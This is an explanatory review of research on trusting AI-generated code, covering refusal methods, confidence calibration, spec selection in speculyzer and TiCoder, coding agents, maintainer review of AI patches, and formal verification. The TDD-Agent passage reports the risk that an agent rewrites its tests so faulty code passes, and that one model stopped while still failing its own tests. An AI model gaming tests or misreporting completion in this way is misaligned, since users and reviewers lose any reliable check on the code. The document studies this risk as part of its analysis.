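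Zhou and colleagues measure the precision of refusals, meaning the share of refused tasks that the model could not do reliably. CodeRefuser's precision was on average 26.5 percentage points higher than that of the best existing method. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder on MBPP, it met the risk limit by refusing about 30% of tasks, while a method based on the model's token probabilities had to refuse over 80%. But when CodeRefuser judged by group size, about half of its refusals for that model on MBPP were unnecessary. Once CodeRefuser accepts a task, another method has to choose which program to return.

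Both guarantees assume that new problems come from the same distribution as the calibration problems. Zhou and colleagues report no significant decline when they calibrated on MBPP and tested on HumanEval, but with the group-size version, the precision of refusals fell from 73% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder and rose from 61% to 72% for another model, WizardCoder. They tested only Python tasks, and their method does not suit programs whose correct output can vary from run to run.

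### Where confidence scores for code fail

A model's token probabilities are easy to obtain, but they mostly measure how predictable the text is. Siddiq and colleagues used them to predict whether code from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash was secure, meaning it passed its functional tests and resisted a test attack. The calibration error was about 0.80 because the probabilities were high but fewer than a fifth of the programs were secure.

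Averaging token probabilities over a whole program can also hide a low-probability edit. A model repairing a bug copies most of the code unchanged and assigns those tokens probabilities near one, so the edit barely changes the average. Lin and colleagues therefore used the probability of the least likely token, which separated correct from incorrect repairs much better. On a set of 777 JavaScript and TypeScript bugs, with only exact matches to the reference fix counted as correct, the rescaled scores filled five to nine of the ten bins, compared with one to three for scores based on the whole output.

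The least likely token was less helpful for ranking changes requested in code reviews. Lin and colleagues suggest that a reviewer's comment often allows several good edits, so a low probability may reflect only the number of good options. Rathnasuriya and Yang tested 16 measures of uncertainty on code generation and on finding defects and vulnerabilities, and none worked reliably across all the tasks.

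Asking the model for its confidence has problems too. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports a test on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a solution changes 107 lines in four files on average. After each attempt, an agent with read-only access estimated the chance that the attempt had succeeded.

| Model family | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
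| GPT | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini | 77% | 22% |
| Claude | 61% | 27% |

Lowering all the estimates would correct the averages, but no threshold could have separated successes from failures well, because their estimates overlapped almost completely.

The size of the surrounding codebase may also matter. Siddiq and colleagues compared small self-contained Python tasks with security fixes in real repositories. The calibration error of GPT-4o-mini's stated confidence was 0.411 on the small tasks and 0.697 on the repository fixes. The share of outputs that were insecure despite a confidence of at least 80% rose from 16.9% to 83.2%. The repository tasks also involved other languages and asked for fixes to existing code, so size alone may not explain the change. But HumanEval and MBPP consist of small self-contained functions, so speculyzer's results provide little evidence of how reliable its probabilities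 would be in a large codebase.

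## Helping a person decide whether to accept the code

Speculyzer displays one of the generated specs beside its chosen program so that the user can compare the program's behaviour with what she wanted. She could not tell what the program does from a probability of 80% alone.

### Choosing which spec to show

A program usually passes many specs, and some are useless as explanations. Key and colleagues give the example of a spec requiring a program's output to equal itself, which every program satisfies. They look for a spec that is true of the chosen program and false of as many other sampled programs as possible.

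The idea comes from *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (Pu, Ellis and colleagues, 2020), which treats program synthesis as communication between a speaker who has a program in mind and a listener who must guess it from examples. In the paper's simplest case, the speaker describes an unbroken line on a row of four cells by marking some cells as filled or empty. If the speaker marks the second and third cells as filled, four lines fit, and a listener who takes the examples literally gives each a probability of 25%. But a speaker who meant a longer line would often have marked other cells. A listener who allows for this gives 31% to the line that covers only the second and third cells, and between 19% and 28% to each of the others.

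Pu and colleagues had 48 people describe grid patterns to two kinds of computer listener, a literal one and one that took into account why they had chosen their examples. People communicated more efficiently with the second kind. Speculyzer reverses the roles, making the computer the speaker and the person the listener. It already has a program, p\*, and looks for the spec from which a literal listener would be most likely to guess that program.

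Key and colleagues start by giving the same probability to every pair of a sampled program and a generated spec that the program satisfies, and zero to all other pairs. For any spec s that p\* satisfies, dividing the probability of the pair (p\*, s) by the total for all pairs that contain s gives

P(p\* | s) = 1 / (number of sampled programs that satisfy s)

This probability is highest for the spec that the fewest programs satisfy, so speculyzer ranks specs by selectivity. The table shows this ranking for the sub_list example, with program A as the chosen program.

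| Spec | Programs that pass | Probability of A given the spec |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 3, 1] minus [1, 1, 1] gives [1, 2, 0] | A, B | 1/2 |
| [5, 5] minus [5, 5] gives [0, 0] | A, B, C | 1/3 |
| Output is as long as each input | A, B, C, D | 1/4 |
| [4, 1] minus [1, 2] gives [3, 1] | none | 0 |

Speculyzer would show the first test. Only programs outside A's cluster affect the order, because program B passes everything that A passes and so adds one to each count.

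### When the spec exposes a wrong program

Key and colleagues want a wrong program to come with a spec that the program satisfies but that doesn't match what the user asked for. Suppose speculyzer had chosen program C, which subtracts the lists in the wrong order, and the model had written a test in which [2, 3, 1] minus [1, 1, 1] gives [−1, −2, 0]. Only C passes that test, so speculyzer would show the test to the user, who would probably notice the minus signs.

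Without that extra test, the rule fails. C passes only the [5, 5] test and the length relation, so speculyzer shows the user the [5, 5] test, which is the more selective of the two. Because that test is correct, a user who checks it will find nothing wrong and may accept C, even though C subtracts backwards. The [1, 2, 0] test would have revealed the error, but speculyzer never shows a test that its chosen program fails.

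The rule also fails when nearly all the sampled programs share a mistake. They then pass the same specs, so a test that would show a person the mistake has about as many passing programs as a test that checks nothing.

### How programmers rated the specs

Key and colleagues recruited 22 programmers, mostly computer science students, and showed each of them eight programs that speculyzer had ranked highly. Each program came with three specs that it satisfied: the top-ranked one, the bottom-ranked one and one picked at random. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much each spec helped show whether the program was correct.

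Participants preferred top-ranked specs to random ones, and random ones to bottom-ranked ones. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.05) but small. The average ratings differed by only 0.14 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If the ratings followed a bell curve, a top-ranked spec would beat a random one in about 54% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance.

Twenty-two people rating eight programs would give 176 ratings for each kind of spec. With that many ratings, a difference of this size would not be significant in an unpaired t-test (p would be about 0.19). Key and colleagues say only that their t-test was two-tailed, but it was presumably also paired, comparing the ratings that each person gave to the two kinds of spec for the same program.

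The random specs were also a weak baseline. In the example Key and colleagues print, the program computes the derivative of a polynomial. The top-ranked spec recalculates every coefficient of the answer, while the random spec contains only a description and a to-do comment, so it checks nothing. One would expect people to rate the top-ranked spec much higher, so the small average difference is rather disappointing.

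Key and colleagues conclude that their rule gives better explanations than the language model alone, and they say these explanations let people decide whether a program is correct. The study doesn't establish the second claim, because participants rated how helpful a spec was and nobody measured whether they judged the programs correctly. The [5, 5] test might well get a high rating beside program C, even though it would lead the user to the wrong decision. The participants may also have seen few wrong programs, since Speculyzer's top choice is usually correct on these benchmarks.

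### Asking the user about tests

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, measured whether people made the right decision. Their system, TiCoder, also has a language model write programs and tests, but it asks the user whether a test should pass before showing any code. TiCoder then discards every program whose result on that test contradicts the user's answer.

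TiCoder picks the test that splits the programs most evenly, because either answer then removes about half of them. It scores each test by dividing the size of the smaller group by the size of the larger. In the sub_list example, two programs pass the [1, 2, 0] test and two fail it, so that test scores 1. The [5, 5] test scores 1/3 and the other two specs score 0. TiCoder would therefore ask about the same test that speculyzer shows with program A. With 100 programs, the two rules can differ a lot. If speculyzer has chosen one of only three programs that pass a test, it will favour that test, whereas TiCoder would choose a test that 50 programs pass.

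TiCoder also works when speculyzer would have chosen program C. It would still ask the user about the [1, 2, 0] test, and a "yes" would remove both C and D.

Fifteen programmers, some from Microsoft and others PhD students, took part in the study. Each did three short MBPP tasks, with a different assistant for each. In every task, they had to identify the one correct program among five; the other four had bugs that GPT-3.5 had produced. The first assistant just showed all five programs. The other two were versions of TiCoder that first presented two tests. Participants using one version said whether each test should pass, while those using the other supplied the expected output, which was hidden.

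| | No questions | Should this test pass? | What is the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged correctly | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load, out of 100 | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the rise to 64% and the differences in time were not. Both versions of TiCoder significantly reduced the mental load that participants reported.

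Participants found it harder to supply an output than to check one. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, and a test used the list [1, 2, 4, 6]. Everyone who saw the test with the answer 0 agreed with it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues suspect that some people would also have accepted 3 if the assistant had proposed it. After a mistake like this, TiCoder discards every correct program, so the researchers recommend letting users skip a question.

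The conditions favoured TiCoder because Fakhoury and colleagues chose the tests so that correct answers would always remove one or two of the wrong programs, leaving participants with fewer to compare. In a larger experiment on MBPP and HumanEval, they used the benchmarks' reference solutions in place of a person. Asking up to five questions raised pass@1 by about 46 percentage points on average across four models. Unlike a reference solution, a real user would make mistakes and may be unable to judge tests that need a complicated setup.

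### Coding agents in real projects

Systems like the one in the GitHub thought experiment now exist. Coding agents can explore a whole repository, edit its files and run its tests. *TDD-Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that writes tests for a function before writing the function. It then runs the tests and revises the code, the tests or both, for up to ten rounds. It keeps improving a single program, whereas Speculyzer chooses among 100 finished ones.

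TDD-Agent correctly completed 78% of 455 functions from eight Python repositories when using GPT-5-mini, compared with 61% for mini-SWE-agent, a widely used agent. With DeepSeek-V3.2, TDD-Agent completed 91% and mini-SWE-agent 84%.

An agent that is allowed to rewrite its tests could change them so that faulty code passes, and Konstantinou and colleagues' results suggest that this is a real danger. Yu and colleagues checked for it by running the generated tests on the repositories' own solutions and on versions with deliberately added bugs. Over the rounds, the tests generally became more accurate and caught more of the bugs. But one of the three models, Qwen3-Coder, sometimes stopped while its code was still failing its own tests. A user should therefore see the test results as well as the finished code.

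A project's maintainers may reject code even if it passes good tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source Python projects to review 296 patches that AI agents had written for issues in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the 47 human patches they also reviewed, all of which the projects had merged, so their decisions were noisy. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%.

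After the correction, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the benchmark's tests. Some patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else or failed to fix the issue. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower under the maintainers' judgement than on the tests.

METR points out that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor can usually revise a patch after review. Better prompting might also fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better. But the maintainers ignored missing tests, which favoured the agents.

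Tests can also be too strict. In an analysis of coding benchmarks, OpenAI notes that developers often write the tests in a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) to check that specific change, so a different but valid solution can fail them. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample, where maintainers found valid patches that had failed the tests for only one of 27 issues.

Given METR's result, speculyzer's estimate of the probability that code passes tests can be far higher than the probability that a maintainer would accept it. If maintainers accept half of the patches that pass, a patch with a 90% chance of passing has about a 45% chance of acceptance. The regression could be trained on maintainers' decisions instead, but its features mostly describe how programs behave on specs, so they would contain little information about whether the code is readable or follows a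 project's conventions.

### What happens to human review

The engineer in the thought experiment had to read every fix or let bugs through. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that faced a similar choice. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening about twice as many pull requests as in early 2025, and AI had written around 90% of them.

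The number of pull requests had tripled, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer from about 39% to 21%. AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

This did not obviously cause many more bugs. Developers reverted no larger a share of changes than before, and they did not open bug fixes unusually often after merging AI-written code. The thought experiment may therefore be too pessimistic about code that nobody reads closely. But these measures count only bugs that somebody noticed, and the thought experiment was about subtle ones. The company also relied on AI to review AI-written code. Key and colleagues had warned against this, arguing that one inscrutable network cannot guarantee another.

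### Proofs and formal specifications

Key and colleagues suggest using richer specs and formal verifiers instead of test runs. A proof covers every input the spec allows, while a test covers one and speculyzer checks a relation on only a few. A verifier could not have proved the length relation for program D, because [5, 5] minus [5, 5] is a counterexample.

Verification would also avoid a security risk. Speculyzer runs 100 untrusted programs for every problem, and a harmful one could do damage unless the user isolates it from the rest of her system.

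A proof checker is an ordinary program that tests each step of a proof by fixed rules. People can therefore use a proof written by a language model without having to trust the model. This partly answers the objection to using one neural network to check another's output, because the program that accepts or rejects the proof is not a neural network.

Engineers already use proofs for some critical software. *Automatically Engineering Trusted Software* (Brun, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) cites CompCert, a verified compiler that Airbus uses for aircraft control systems, and the verified cryptographic code in Firefox and Chrome. Writing these proofs takes a lot of work. CompCert needed about 100,000 lines of proof for 42,000 lines of compiler code, and Amazon's S3 storage team has verified only the critical parts of the service's design.

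Brun and colleagues believe language models can make formal verification easier. They propose a system that works out a formal specification in conversation with the user, writes code to match it, and then proves that the code matches. They think such a system could exist in five to ten years.

Such a proof would establish only that the code satisfies the specification. Suppose a specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass verification. Brun and colleagues' example rules that program out by also requiring the output to contain the same elements as the input, but somebody has to notice that this second condition is necessary.

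A language model can also formalise the wrong request. If it misreads sub_list in the way that led to program D, it may specify that the output should contain every element of the first list that does not appear in the second, then write D and prove it correct. The proof would be valid, but the user wanted to subtract numbers. Key and colleagues concede that their approach cannot match synthesis from hand-written logic, and that would still be true if a verifier replaced the test runs.

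A user who can't read logic may still be able to judge what a specification implies. She could reject the specification for D if she learned that it makes [5, 5] minus [5, 5] an empty list. Brun and colleagues want to use test cases and counterexamples this way during the conversation with the user. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), the first paper on TiCoder, also named richer formal specifications as a next step. The choice of example would matter here too. Programs A and C both return [0, 0] for [5, 5] minus [5, 5], so a user who saw only that case could not tell which list the specification subtracts from the other.
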